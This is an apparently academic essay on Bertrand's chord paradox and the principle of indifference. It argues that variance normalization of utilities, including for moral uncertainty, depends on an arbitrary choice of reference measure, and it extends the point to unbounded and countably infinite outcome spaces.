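Let X take values in an interval from a to b, and let F be its cumulative distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. Assume that no single value has positive probability, so F has no jumps, and that every subinterval has positive probability, so F has no flat stretches. Then F rises from 0 at a to 1 at b and takes each value in between exactly once, so F(x) identifies the outcome x just as a cube's volume identifies its side length.

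Now describe outcomes by the parameter U = F(X). For any u between 0 and 1, U is at most u exactly when X is at most F⁻¹(u), and the probability of that is

F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

A quantity between 0 and 1 is uniform if its chance of being at most u is u, for every u in that range. So the distribution we started with, whatever its shape, is uniform in the parameter F.

The converse also holds. If h is a continuous, increasing parameter running from 0 to 1, and h(X) is uniform, then the probability that X is at most x equals h(x), so h is the cumulative distribution function of X. Choosing which parameter to treat as uniform on an interval is therefore the same as choosing a distribution. In the chord problem, for example, *Intersections of random chords of a circle* (2025) records that a random midpoint lies within distance r of the centre with probability r². This method therefore makes d² uniform.

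Even a very lopsided distribution is uniform in some parameter. Suppose a distribution spreads 99 percent of its weight evenly over cubes with sides between 0.70 and 0.71 centimetres, and the remaining 1 percent evenly over all the others. The matching parameter gives cubes with sides up to 0.70 the labels from 0 to about 0.007, cubes with sides between 0.70 and 0.71 the labels from there to about 0.997, and larger cubes the remaining labels up to 1. Each cube size has its own label, and equal intervals of the parameter have equal weight.

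It may be right to count only natural parameters, on the grounds that nobody would describe cubes this way, but doing so adds a premise. The principle of indifference was supposed to rely on the absence of reasons, and this restriction requires a reason for preferring one parameter to another. The premise doesn't always single out one parameter either, since side, face area and volume are all natural, and so are wavelength and frequency.

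Another response is to look for a measure that favours no parameter, one that stays the same however we stretch the scale. Sassoli de Bianchi has a short proof that none exists. We can turn any interval into any other by stretching and compressing different parts of a bounded scale, so such a measure must give every interval the same weight, c. But an interval can contain two others that don't overlap, so c is at least 2c. Hence c is zero, and the total cannot be 1.

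### More than one dimension

Most outcomes take more than one number to describe. The change-of-variables formula still holds, but its last factor becomes a determinant of partial derivatives, which compares small areas or volumes instead of lengths. On a disk, a small patch that covers a given range of distances and directions has an area proportional to its distance from the centre. A measure that is uniform in distance and direction therefore puts more weight near the centre than one that is uniform in area. This is why a random point on a random radius gives 1/2 and a random midpoint gives 1/4.

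In several dimensions too, any distribution with a continuous, positive density on a box becomes uniform under a suitable relabelling. We replace the first coordinate with its cumulative distribution function, the second with its cumulative distribution function given the first, and so on. The Jacobian determinant of this relabelling is the product of the successive conditional densities, which equals the original joint density. Dividing the joint density by this determinant gives 1, so the new coordinates are uniform. But the match between parameters and distributions is no longer one to one, because different parameters can give the same uniform distribution. For example, we can twist a disk by turning each circle around the centre through a different angle, which changes the coordinates but preserves area.

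The choice of parameter also makes a larger difference as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose an outcome consists of the sizes of ten separate cubes. The chance that every side is below 1/2 is about one in a thousand if the sides are uniform and independent, but about one in a billion if the volumes are.

### Is the question badly posed?

Bertrand concluded that none of his three answers was right or wrong and that the question was "badly posed". He took this to show that an instruction to choose at random among infinitely many cases is not sufficient.

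The philosopher Louis Marinoff accepted the diagnosis but not the conclusion about infinite sets. In *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994), Marinoff argues that the original wording is vague and that each precise version has a single, consistent answer. A version is precise if it specifies the procedure that generates the chord. Marinoff works through several procedures and allows that there may be infinitely many. On this view, the answers 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 do not conflict, because they answer different questions.

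Van Fraassen had already objected to this kind of reply. He argued that if we have to be told which parameter is uniform, we no longer need a principle of indifference, which was meant to fill in what a problem leaves out. Marinoff can fairly answer that giving a parameter a uniform distribution still applies the principle, but the principle is then far weaker than the one Bertrand attacked.

Shackel sorts the possible replies into two strategies. The distinction strategy, which Marinoff uses, is to treat the question as several different questions, each with its own answer. The well-posing strategy is to treat it as one question with one right answer that we have yet to identify. Shackel argues that neither has succeeded.

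Shackel rejects the distinction strategy, holding that Bertrand asked about random choice in general and that the question makes sense as asked. The principle of indifference is meant to handle ignorance, including ignorance of which procedure produced the chord. So we should be indifferent between the procedures too, an idea Shackel calls meta-indifference. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, or about 0.36, but this average depends on which procedures are included. *On Bertrand's Paradox and a Bridge Between the Principle of Indifference* (Caputo and Buonocore, 2025) discusses a fourth, which picks a point uniformly along a diameter and uses it to locate the far end of the chord. This procedure also gives 1/4, and including it lowers the average to 1/3. Adding a lever in the trolley case similarly changed what the bystander should do.

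To avoid depending on a list, we would have to average over all possible probability measures, which requires a measure on the set of measures. Shackel sees no natural candidate, so we would again face the problem of choosing a measure. Being indifferent between the candidates would only raise the same problem again, because it would require a measure on the set of candidates.

Attempts at the well-posing strategy also face objections. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued for 1/2 because the answer should not depend on the circle's size or position, but Shackel replies that Jaynes actually calculated the answer to a question about straws thrown onto a floor. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) likewise concludes that the result depends on how one selects the chords. The philosopher Franz Brentano defended 1/4 in his notes. He started from the answer for a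 random point on a radius and corrected it for how far midpoints travel when the circle turns. In *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024), Shackel points out that the same correction changes the answer for random endpoints to 1/7.

Shackel also tries to rule out the answer 1/4. All the diameters share one midpoint, so the midpoint method gives this infinite family of chords a probability of zero, which he finds unacceptable. But this objection would also disqualify the other two methods. A diameter is a chord with d exactly equal to 0, and all three densities in the table above give any single value of d a probability of zero.

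Recent work mostly sides with Marinoff and ties each answer to a physical procedure. *Random* gives simple examples. If we toss a coin of radius 1 onto a floor ruled with parallel lines 2 units apart, the line it lands on marks a chord, and the chance of a long chord is 1/2. If we fix a needle to the rim of a disk and spin it, the chance is 1/3. *Statistical Contextual Explanation of Quantum Paradoxes* (2025) treats probabilities in general as properties of particular random experiments. Caputo and Buonocore describe a mechanical device for each of Bertrand's methods and conclude that all the answers are equally valid, each in its own probability space.

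But naming a device may not be enough to fix the answer, because the answer also depends on where the device tends to stop. For the random midpoint, Caputo and Buonocore use a straw that spins around the centre of the circle and a second straw that slides along it. The middle of the second straw marks the chord's midpoint. They assume that equal areas are equally likely to contain the midpoint, which makes the chance of a long chord 1/4. If the sliding straw is instead equally likely to stop anywhere along the spinning one, the chance is 1/2.

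Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, offers a more elaborate defence and answers Shackel's regress directly. Suppose we divide a scale into n cells of equal length and pick a probability distribution at random, using any procedure that is just as likely to pick the same distribution with its weights rearranged among the cells. Every cell then has the same expected weight, which must be 1/n because the weights sum to 1. This holds however finely we divide the scale. The average distribution is therefore uniform whichever such procedure we use, so we don't have to choose between them and the regress stops.

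However, it stops only for someone who already knows which cells are equal. If we divide the cubes into cells of equal side length, the average is uniform in side length, and the chance of a side below 1/2 is 1/2. If we use cells of equal volume, the same theorem gives 1/8. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes to Shackel that averaging cannot produce a notion of size, which has to come from a model of the thing thrown. For example, a stick thrown across the circle gives 1/2, two pebbles tossed onto its circumference give 1/3, and one pebble tossed inside it gives 1/4.

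The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, read the paradox as a proof that relabelling outcomes need not carry one uniform measure into another, which also follows from the change-of-variables formula. The two sides still disagree about whether a principle that cannot give an answer without a scale should be called a principle of indifference.

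### When nothing is drawn at random

The weights of the reference measure in variance normalization only set a scale and don't describe a random procedure, such as a factory's output or a thrown stick, so the replies that appeal to a procedure lose their support. Something like Marinoff's point still holds, because any two utility functions with finite, non-zero variance have a definite exchange rate once we say which parameter is uniform. But someone who has to make a decision needs one exchange rate, not a list of conditional ones. A physicist faced with Bertrand's question can ask how the chord was made, or throw a stick a thousand times and count. But when we normalize utilities over every possible temperature of a room, there is no procedure to ask about, and no observed frequency could show that a measure was wrong. A machine that sets the thermostat at random wouldn't help, because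 we would have to choose the measure to design it.

Norton himself avoids the paradox without relying on a procedure. He keeps the idea that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them, but doesn't require that we do so with probabilities. In complete ignorance, every claim that logic neither proves nor rules out gets the same degree of support. "The side is below 1/2" then has as much support as "the side is below 1/4", and no contradiction follows. But these degrees of support don't add up as probabilities do. A mean and a variance require weights that add up, so we can't use this solution to normalize utilities.

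That leaves the well-posing strategy, which would need a principle for selecting a parameter without reference to how the outcomes came about. Shackel claims only that no known principle makes this strategy work for the chords, not that he has refuted it in general.

Choosing a reference measure is in one respect less demanding than answering Bertrand's question about the chord. A wrong probability for the chord would cost a gambler money, but a reference measure makes no predictions. People could therefore agree to treat side length as uniform without saying anything false, much as they agree on the length of a metre. Unlike the choice of the metre, however, this convention can give some people an advantage. Treating side length as uniform puts more weight on small cubes than treating volume as uniform does. This generally raises the standard deviation of a utility function that varies mainly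 among small cubes, so normalization reduces that function's influence. People whose preferences concern different sizes of cube would then have reason to disagree about the convention. The principle of equal say can't settle their disagreement, because variance normalization measures a function's influence by its variance, which depends on the measure in dispute.

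## How the parameterization sets the exchange rate between utilities

Extending the geometric argument for variance normalization from a finite list of options to a continuum requires a measure from the outset, even though the argument starts from distance and doesn't mention weights.

### Distance on an infinite space

With n outcomes, the distance from a utility function to the nearest flat function is √n times the utility function's standard deviation. Suppose the outcomes are cubes with sides of up to 1 centimetre, and a function values each cube at its side length. The distance is about 2.9 with 100 evenly spaced side lengths and about 29 with 10,000. As n goes to infinity, so does the distance for this function and any other whose standard deviation doesn't shrink towards zero.

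We could instead take the ratio of two functions' distances before letting n grow, so that the factor √n cancels. The ratio converges, but its limit depends on whether we space the cubes evenly by side length or by volume.

The better repair is to average the squared differences instead of adding them up. The distance between two functions f and g is then the square root of

∫ (f − g)² dμ,

where the integral averages over outcomes using the weights of a measure μ. Mathematicians call the space of functions with this distance L²(μ). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't carry out this extension, but their result survives it. If f has mean m and standard deviation σ under μ, its squared distance from the flat function with value a is

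∫ (f − a)² dμ = σ² + (m − a)².

This is smallest when a = m, so the distance to the nearest flat function is exactly σ.

The drawback is that the definition of distance now depends on μ. We favoured Euclidean distance partly because it treats all directions in the space alike, but the distance in L²(μ) does so for every μ, so this property can't help us choose one. With a finite list, we could get equal weights by requiring that swapping two options make no difference, but no measure on a continuum stays the same under every relabelling, as the previous section showed.

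The argument from voting power also requires a measure. In the theorem behind it, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply the squared gap between each pair of options by the probability that each of the two comes up in a decision. They prove the theorem for a countable set of options (one whose members we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on) and suspect that it also holds for larger sets, with integrals replacing some of the sums.

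The exchange rate depends on μ even if each decision has only finitely many options. If a decision consists of n options drawn independently from μ, the expected variance of a utility function among them is (n − 1)/n times its variance under μ. This factor is the same for every utility function, so the exchange rate is still the ratio of the standard deviations under μ.

### Two people and a cube

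Say two people have to agree on the size of a cube. One wants it to be as wide as possible and has the utility function u = L, where L is the side in centimetres. The other wants to use as little material as possible and has v = −L³. If both count equally, the best cube is the one with the highest value of

L/σᵤ − L³/σᵥ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives L² = σᵥ/(3σᵤ).

If side length is uniform, the average of L is 1/2 and the average of L² is 1/3, so the variance of u is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The averages of L³ and L⁶ are 1/4 and 1/7, so the variance of v is 1/7 − 1/16 = 9/112. If volume is uniform, the averages of L and L² are 3/4 and 3/5, so the variance of u is 3/80, and the variance of v is 1/12. The table adds the case of uniform face area. Its last column gives the normalized total for the largest cube. The total for no cube (L = 0) is always 0.

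| What is uniform | σᵤ | σᵥ | σᵤ/σᵥ | Best side (cm) | Total for L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.289 | 0.283 | 1.018 | 0.572 | −0.06 |
| Face area | 0.236 | 0.300 | 0.786 | 0.651 | 0.91 |
| Volume | 0.194 | 0.289 | 0.671 | 0.705 | 1.70 |

If side length is uniformly distributed, the two people should make a cube with a side of 0.572 centimetres, and if they could only choose between the largest cube and none, they should make none. If volume is uniformly distributed instead, the best side is 0.705 centimetres and the largest cube is much better than none, even though neither person's preferences have changed. A uniform volume puts most of the weight on large cubes, which have similar sides, so σᵤ falls by a third. This raises the first person's normalized stakes in the choice between the largest cube and none from 3.46 to 5.16, while the second person's barely change, from 3.53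 to 3.46.

Side and volume are fairly distant from each other as parameters, but a much smaller change is enough to reverse the second choice. If Lᵏ is uniform, the average of Lʲ is k/(k + j), and working through the variances gives

(σᵤ/σᵥ)² = (k + 6)(k + 3)² / (9(k + 2)(k + 1)²).

This falls below 1 when k is about 1.05. So treating L^1.1 as uniform instead of L is enough to make the largest cube better than none.

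### How far the exchange rate can move

The possible values of the exchange rate σᵤ/σᵥ have a simple description. The derivation given here is not taken from the literature on normalization, but it starts from a fact already used in the voting argument. If X and X′ are independent draws from μ, then

Var(u) = ½E[(u(X) − u(X′))²],

because expanding the square gives 2E[u²] − 2(E[u])², which is twice the variance. Hence

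σᵤ²/σᵥ² = E[(u(X) − u(X′))²] / E[(v(X) − v(X′))²].

For any two outcomes x and y, call |u(x) − u(y)|/|v(x) − v(y)| their gap ratio. It is infinite if only the denominator is zero, and we can ignore pairs for which the numerator is zero too. Let a be the infimum of the gap ratios over all pairs, and b the supremum. For every pair, the squared gap in u is at least a² times the squared gap in v. Averaging over pairs preserves this inequality whatever the weights, so σᵤ/σᵥ is at least a and, by the same reasoning, at most b.

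Every rate strictly between a and b is attainable if u and v are continuous and the outcomes form a closed, bounded interval or box. These conditions make both variances finite. For any target rate in this range, some pair of outcomes has a gap ratio below the target. If we put half the weight on each outcome, both standard deviations are half the corresponding gaps, so the exchange rate equals the gap ratio. A measure concentrated on two points isn't uniform in any parameter, so we spread each half smoothly over a tiny neighbourhood and move a small amount of weight to all the other outcomes. Since u and v are continuous, we can make the resulting change in the rate as small as we like, which gives a measure with positive density everywhere and a rate still below the target.

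We can build a second measure in the same way from a pair whose gap ratio is above the target. We then blend the two measures, gradually shifting the weight from the first to the second. The variances change continuously, and the variance of v never reaches zero, because v isn't constant and every region always has some weight. The exchange rate therefore moves continuously from below the target to above it, so some blend gives exactly the target rate. That blend has positive density everywhere, so it is uniform in some parameter.

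For the cubes, the gap ratio of sides x and y is 1/(x² + xy + y²). It approaches 1/3 for two cubes of nearly full size and grows without limit as both cubes shrink toward size zero, so the exchange rate can be any number above 1/3. At exchange rate R, the best side is 1/√(3R), so every side strictly between 0 and 1 is best under some parameterization.

Some of these parameterizations are much stranger than others. To make 0.1 the best side, we could spread almost all the weight evenly over cubes with sides below 0.175, leaving no more than about a millionth for all the larger cubes, but few people would defend that choice. Powers of L can't make 0.1 the best side, since the best side stays above 0.43 however small k is. Ordinary parameters are enough, though, to move the best side from 0.572 to 0.705.

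The range shrinks to a single value only if all gap ratios are equal. Suppose they are, and take three outcomes with v(x) < v(y) < v(z). The gap in v between x and z is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and each gap in u is the same multiple of the corresponding gap in v, so u(y) must lie between u(x) and u(z) in the same proportion. This makes u an increasing or decreasing affine function of v. If it is increasing, the two people have the same preferences and nothing to settle. If it is decreasing, their preferences are exactly opposed, so the normalized functions cancel when weighted equally, and otherwise their weighted sum ranks outcomes as the person with more weight does. The measure therefore has no effect on the exchange rate only when we don't need an exchange rate to reach a decision.

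### Utilities about different things

In the cube example, the exchange rate has a lower limit because both people care about the same dimension. There is no such limit when the two utility functions depend on features that can vary independently. Suppose outcomes are the points of a square, with u = x and v = y. The gap ratio is 0 for two points that differ only in y and infinite for two that differ only in x, so any positive exchange rate is attainable.

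Suppose that one flatmate cares only about a room's temperature and the other only about its brightness, which can be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 lux. The second flatmate values every doubling of brightness equally. If the measure is uniform over doublings, the standard deviation of the second flatmate's utility is 1.92 doublings. If it is uniform over lux, most of the weight goes to bright rooms that are less than two doublings apart, and the standard deviation falls to 1.28. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation increases the second flatmate's influence by half, while the first flatmate's scale stays the same.

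The same calculation applies to the dispute between average and total utilitarianism, which was used earlier to motivate equal say. Suppose that, under the reference measure, wellbeing per person, w, has a mean of zero and is independent of population size, N. A world's value is w on the average view and Nw on the total view, so the standard deviation of the total view is √E[N²] times that of the average view. After variance normalization, the two views therefore assign the same value to any world with √E[N²] people.

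If every population up to ten billion is equally likely, the total and average views give equal weight to an extra unit of wellbeing for everyone when the population is about 5.8 billion. If the logarithm of the population is uniform between one person and ten billion, they give it equal weight at about 1.5 billion. In a world of eight billion, the extra unit then counts for 1.4 times as much on the total view as on the average view under the first measure, and 5.4 times as much under the second. If populations range uniformly up to 10¹⁰⁰, the total view has practically no influence in our world. Normalization was supposed to replace the arbitrary choice of a population at which the two theories agree, but choosing the measure also sets that population, less visibly.

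*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, adds a third theory, exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. If the measure is uniform over populations up to eight billion, then giving everyone in a world of eight billion one more unit counts for about 77,000 times as much on the exponential view as on the average view. If the measure runs up to eight billion and twenty, the same change counts for only 0.07 times as much, so the exponential view goes from dominating the decision to hardly affecting it.

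The post normalizes over policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation, and counts them equally if there are finitely many. The result depends on details that are irrelevant to every theory. Suppose an agent will face one of two equally likely situations, each with two possible acts, and u concerns only the first situation while v concerns only the second. The standard deviations of u and v are then equal. If the agent in the first situation also notices which of n equally likely colours a distant star has, a policy can respond to each colour differently. The expected value of u becomes an average over n separate choices, so its standard deviation falls by a factor of √n. With a hundred colours, u counts for ten times as much after normalization as it did before, and dividing the colours more finely increases this factor without limit.

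The post calls this failure "a big worry" because we can't set irrelevant variables aside before normalizing. A measure that gave no weight to policies that respond to the star would avoid the problem. But someone would have to decide which variables are irrelevant, and a variable judged irrelevant could still matter under a theory with almost no credence.

### How the scale problem returns

These results support an argument that variance normalization leaves the original difficulty unsolved on a continuum:

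1. Preferences and credences don't determine an exchange rate between two utility functions.
2. Variance normalization sets the rate at σᵤ/σᵥ, computed under a reference measure.
3. Unless one function is an affine function of the other, different measures give different rates, covering the whole range between the smallest and the largest gap ratio.
4. Every rate strictly inside that range comes from a measure that is uniform in some parameter, so asking for a uniform measure excludes none of them.
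5. Preferences, credences and the principle of equal say don't select a parameter.

It follows that the exchange rate is still undetermined within that range, unless something else selects a parameter.

The usual starting point is that preferences don't determine the exchange rate between utilities. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat theories as parties to a negotiation and ensure that their method gives the same answer whichever numbers represent each theory's values. Variance normalization also has this property, but its answer can change when we relabel the outcomes if we declare the new parameter uniform each time.

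One could deny that moral theories need normalization to be comparable. According to *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord believe that many moral theories share a scale that belongs to no particular theory. Theories that share a scale are already comparable, though one might still normalize them to limit the influence of theories with enormous stakes.

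Whether normalization avoids fanaticism also depends on the measure. Baker argues that it does avoid fanaticism, but that it makes the decision rule unacceptably insensitive to stakes. Take the near-absolutist theory from earlier, with a credence of one in a million, and let q be the share of the option space that involves lying. A lie lowers the theory's normalized utility by 1/√(q(1 − q)). In the earlier example q was a tenth, which made the effect negligible. When q is one in a trillion, the drop is a million units, and the expected loss is one unit. The person may then lie only if the benefit exceeds about one standard deviation of utilitarian value, and a smaller q requires an even larger benefit. One in a trillion may seem absurdly low for lying in general, but it would be less absurd for a theory that prohibits a very specific act.

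The claims about the possible rates are mathematical, so the only real room for dispute is over how to choose a parameter. One could say that some parameters are natural and the rest don't count, or that the weights should come from something other than a uniform measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the second approach by using the decision-maker's prior credences. They prefer these to current credences because the exchange rate would otherwise shift as the person learned more. The argument doesn't rule out such proposals, but they have to settle the exchange rate, which variance normalization seemed to do by itself.

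How far normalization without a measure narrows the exchange rate depends on the functions. For the cube, it narrows the range from all positive numbers to numbers above 1/3. For the flatmates, and for any other functions about independent features, it rules out no exchange rates.

### One measure for everyone

A defender of the method can reply that this exaggerates our freedom to choose the scales. Normalization replaces a separate choice of scale for every utility function with a single choice of measure, made before looking at the functions. That choice fixes all the scales, including those of people who join the dispute later. Someone who has declared side length uniform can't switch to volume in a later argument to favor a different side.

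Using a single measure constrains the relative scales most where people's concerns overlap. If a third person's utility function is the sum of two others, its standard deviation can't exceed the sum of theirs or fall below the difference between them. Separate scales would have no such limits. The constraint is weak where concerns don't overlap. If ten people each care about a different coordinate of a ten-dimensional box, we can choose a parameter for each coordinate separately and so produce any ten relative scales with a single measure. Someone who knows what each person cares about can therefore tune the measure for each of them, and in cases of moral uncertainty, the person choosing the measure usually knows the theories already.

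Choosing a measure in real ignorance only removes the suspicion of favouritism. If two people commit in advance, one to side length and one to volume, neither has tuned the result, yet one will recommend a cube of 0.572 centimetres and the other a cube of 0.705. Committing in advance also doesn't distinguish good measures from bad ones. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving one dollar the same value on every theory, which amounts to a reference measure with half its weight on each of two outcomes a dollar apart. This also fixes every scale at once but, as the discussion below the post points out, it risks pathological results for theories that don't care about money, since dividing by a gap close to zero gives them enormous weight. We need a reason that concerns the measures themselves to explain why this one is bad and uniform side length is better.

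### Verdicts that hold under every measure

One could also avoid choosing a measure by acting only on rankings that hold under every measure. If one outcome is at least as good as another on every utility function with positive credence, and better on at least one, it ranks higher under every measure, because normalization only multiplies each function by a positive number.

Disagreements are harder. Suppose x is better than y by a gap g according to u, and worse by a gap h according to v, and that credence in u is p, with the rest in v. Then x wins exactly when

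(p/(1 − p)) × (g/h) > σᵤ/σᵥ.

When the two functions have equal credence, the left side is g/h, one of the gap ratios that determine the range of exchange rates. Unless g/h is the smallest or largest of these ratios, some measures give an exchange rate below it and others give one above it. So a change of measure can reverse almost any choice on which two equally credible functions disagree. For the cubes, it can reverse every such choice, because for any two sizes, some parameterizations favour the larger and others the smaller.

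Unequal credences can settle more comparisons than equal ones. Since the exchange rate for the cubes is always above 1/3, making no cube is better than making the largest one under every measure if credence in u is 25 percent or less. At 20 percent, the best side length is always below half a centimetre. But when the functions concern independent features, the exchange rate can be any positive number, so only certainty in one of them settles a disagreement under every measure.

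The effect of the measure also depends on the size of the outcome space. If only cubes with sides between 0.9 and 1 centimetre are possible, the largest gap ratio is 1.23 times the smallest, and a function with 56 percent of the credence wins every disagreement whatever the measure. For sides between 0.5 and 1, the factor is 4 and the required credence is 80 percent. Over a short interval, most smooth utility functions are close to straight lines, so the choice of measure makes little difference to the exchange rate. Adding outcomes can widen the range of gap ratios but never narrow it. This counts in favour of the narrow account, which uses only the available options, over the broad one, where the exchange rate depends most on the choice of measure.

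*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* uses a set of value functions to represent a moral theory whose values are partly indeterminate, and attributes to the theory only the claims on which all of the functions agree. We could treat the remaining range of exchange rates in the same way, with one normalized total for each admissible measure. According to the paper, when theories supply only rankings, the decision rules that remain usable will generally rule out only weakly dominated options, those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If we admit every measure, we can likewise rule out little more than weakly dominated options when the utility functions are about independent features.

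Admitting fewer measures gives more useful answers. If the two people with the cube agree that some power of L between the first and the third is uniform, but not on which one, the best side lies between 0.572 and 0.705 centimetres. They can then reject a side of 0.5 centimetres without settling which power is uniform, provided they have a reason to exclude powers outside that range.

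## What goes wrong on countably infinite and unbounded spaces

The cubes had a largest size, so choosing a parameter was enough to define a uniform measure. Many outcomes, such as the number of people who will ever live or how long a civilization lasts, have no natural upper limit. Choosing a parameter is not enough for these, because no probability measure is uniform over all the parameter's values.

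### Why equal weights cannot add up to 1

Suppose each of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on gets the same weight w. If w is positive, any collection of more than 1/w numbers has a total weight above 1. If w is zero, the weights add up to zero. Wenmackers (2023) points out in *Uniform probability in cosmology* that the zero case depends on countable additivity, the standard axiom that the weight of the union of an endless sequence of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their weights.

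The real line has the same problem. We can divide it into intervals of length 1, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a uniform measure would have to give them all the same weight. A bounded interval does not have this problem because only finitely many pieces of a given length fit into it.

We could map the line to the interval from −1 to 1 with a function such as x/(1 + |x|) and put a uniform measure on that interval. Half the weight then lies on values of x between −1 and 1, which means within a metre of zero if x is a distance in metres, but within a kilometre if x is in kilometres. The resulting measure depends on the unit, unlike the uniform measure on a bounded scale.

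The probabilist Bruno de Finetti objected to a consequence of countable additivity. Since the weights of the whole numbers have to sum to 1, some finite stretch of them must carry at least 99 percent of the total, and a possibly longer one at least 99.9 percent. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) quotes his complaint that the axiom compels us "to assign practically the entire probability to some finite set of events". For population sizes, someone would have to choose a size above which all populations together count for almost nothing, and the idea of equal weight provides no basis for that choice.

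### Dropping countable additivity

De Finetti instead required only finite additivity, which means that the weights of finitely many non-overlapping sets add up to the weight of their union. Each number can then have weight 0 while all of them together have weight 1.

The obvious way to weight larger sets is by limiting frequency, the value that the set's share of the first n numbers approaches as n grows. Even numbers get 1/2, multiples of four get 1/4, and every finite set gets 0. Some sets have no limiting frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits, which make up about 10 percent of the numbers up to 10,000 and about 90 percent of those up to 100,000. The share keeps swinging between these levels as n grows. Mathematicians can extend the frequencies consistently to every set, but in many different ways.

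Even when the limit exists, it depends on the order of the list. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, every positive whole number appears exactly once, but the even numbers have a limiting frequency of 1/3. Other orders can give them any limiting frequency from 0 to 1. The usual order may well be the right one for population sizes, but there is no similar reason to use it when the outcomes are policies or possible worlds that someone numbered for convenience.

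Requiring that the order make no difference doesn't solve the problem. The proof that no measure stays the same under every stretching of a scale also applies here, because reordering can put the multiples of four, or the other even numbers, where all the even numbers were. Bartha calls a version of this the re-labelling paradox and concludes that no uniform distribution on such a set is independent of the labels. Pruss (2022) finds that requiring symmetry under every reordering leaves almost no probabilities except 0 and 1. Norton keeps this requirement and gives up additive weights, as he did for Bertrand's chords, so his approach again provides no mean or variance.

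A weaker requirement is that adding 1 to every number leaves all weights unchanged. This is the whole-number version of requiring that an interval keep its weight when it slides along a scale, which singles out length on a bounded scale. For whole numbers, the requirement fixes the weight of the even numbers at 1/2 but leaves many other weights undetermined. Lei and Kadane (2018), in *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, consider the chance that two random whole numbers have no common factor above 1. Limiting frequency makes this chance 6/π², or about 0.61, but it can be anything from 0 to 6/π² if we require only that shifting either number makes no difference.

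Imagining a procedure for drawing the number doesn't determine the weights either. *The supertask of an infinite lottery* (Kerkvliet, 2015) models a story in which infinitely many gods each remove a finite number of balls from an urn until one is left. Many different scenarios fit the story, and the notion of uniformity it yields is "unreasonably weak".

The best result in favor of a uniform measure on these spaces is in Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*. They propose a condition stronger than agreement with limiting frequency and show that it determines a unique weight for every set in a large class, including some sets without a limiting frequency. They extend this to the real line and higher-dimensional spaces. But the construction requires distances that are already defined, so anyone who uses it for a reference measure must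 first decide whether outcomes are spaced evenly in x, in x³ or in something else.

### What this does to normalized stakes

Consider a utility function that is 1 on some set of outcomes and 0 on all others. If the set has weight p, the mean is p. Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the mean of the square is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The utility gap between an outcome in the set and one outside it is 1, so the normalized stakes, as with the near-absolutist's lie, are

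1/√(p(1 − p)).

This has its lowest value, 2, when p is 1/2, and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

Someone who only wants the number to be even has normalized stakes of 2 if we list the numbers in the usual order, 2.12 if we list two odd numbers for each even one, and about 10 if we list 99 odd numbers for each even one. Reordering the list can therefore make this person's preference count five times as much, even though each individual number has weight zero in every ordering.

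For someone who only wants the number to be 7, p is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't rescale functions with zero variance because they can't favour any option, but this one favours 7. The function 1/n also has zero variance, even though it gives every number a different utility, because all but finitely many of its values are below any given positive bound. The function n has the opposite problem, because its mean is infinite. Finitely additive weights provide a usable scale only for functions that keep varying as n increases but don't grow without limit.

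The best-known objection to zero weights concerns betting. If every ticket in an infinite lottery has probability zero, it seems fair to promise, for free, to pay a dollar if ticket 1 wins, another if ticket 2 wins, and so on. Some ticket will win, so anyone who makes all these promises is certain to lose a dollar. Bartha takes this kind of argument seriously for degrees of belief. It has little force against a reference measure, because nobody needs to bet with one. Dividing by a zero standard deviation, however, is a problem for normalization itself.

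### Infinitesimal weights

Zero weights seem to cause the problem, so we could replace them with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. In a theory that Wenmackers helped to develop, each whole number has weight 1/α, where α is a particular infinitely large number, and the weights add up to α/α = 1 under a special rule for infinite sums. The even numbers have weight 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α), depending on a choice the theory leaves open. For other sets, this choice can change the weight by more than an infinitesimal.

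In *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne (2000) defends uniform distributions of this kind. He argues that we understand perfectly well what it means for any two whole numbers to be equally likely, since this only compares them. If ordinary probabilities can't represent the comparison, "so much the worse for standard probability functions". Standard probability functions also give the wrong values for lottery tickets. Holding tickets 1 and 2 must be worth more than holding ticket 1 alone, because the pair wins whenever ticket 1 does and sometimes when it doesn't. But if each ticket has probability zero, both holdings have an expected value of zero.

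Roughly, Vallentyne's own principle says that one set of tickets is better than another if it is better in some finite lottery and stays better, by a sufficient margin, however many further tickets we add. This ranks tickets 2 and 3 above ticket 1, and all the multiples of three above the first million numbers. It doesn't rank the multiples of three against the multiples of nineteen, because we can always add enough of either to put that set ahead. Vallentyne thinks these two sets should not be ranked. Suppose a ball rolls along an endless line divided into equal numbered segments. If each multiple of three swaps places with the corresponding multiple of nineteen, the multiples of nineteen become more frequent, yet any two numbers are still equally likely.

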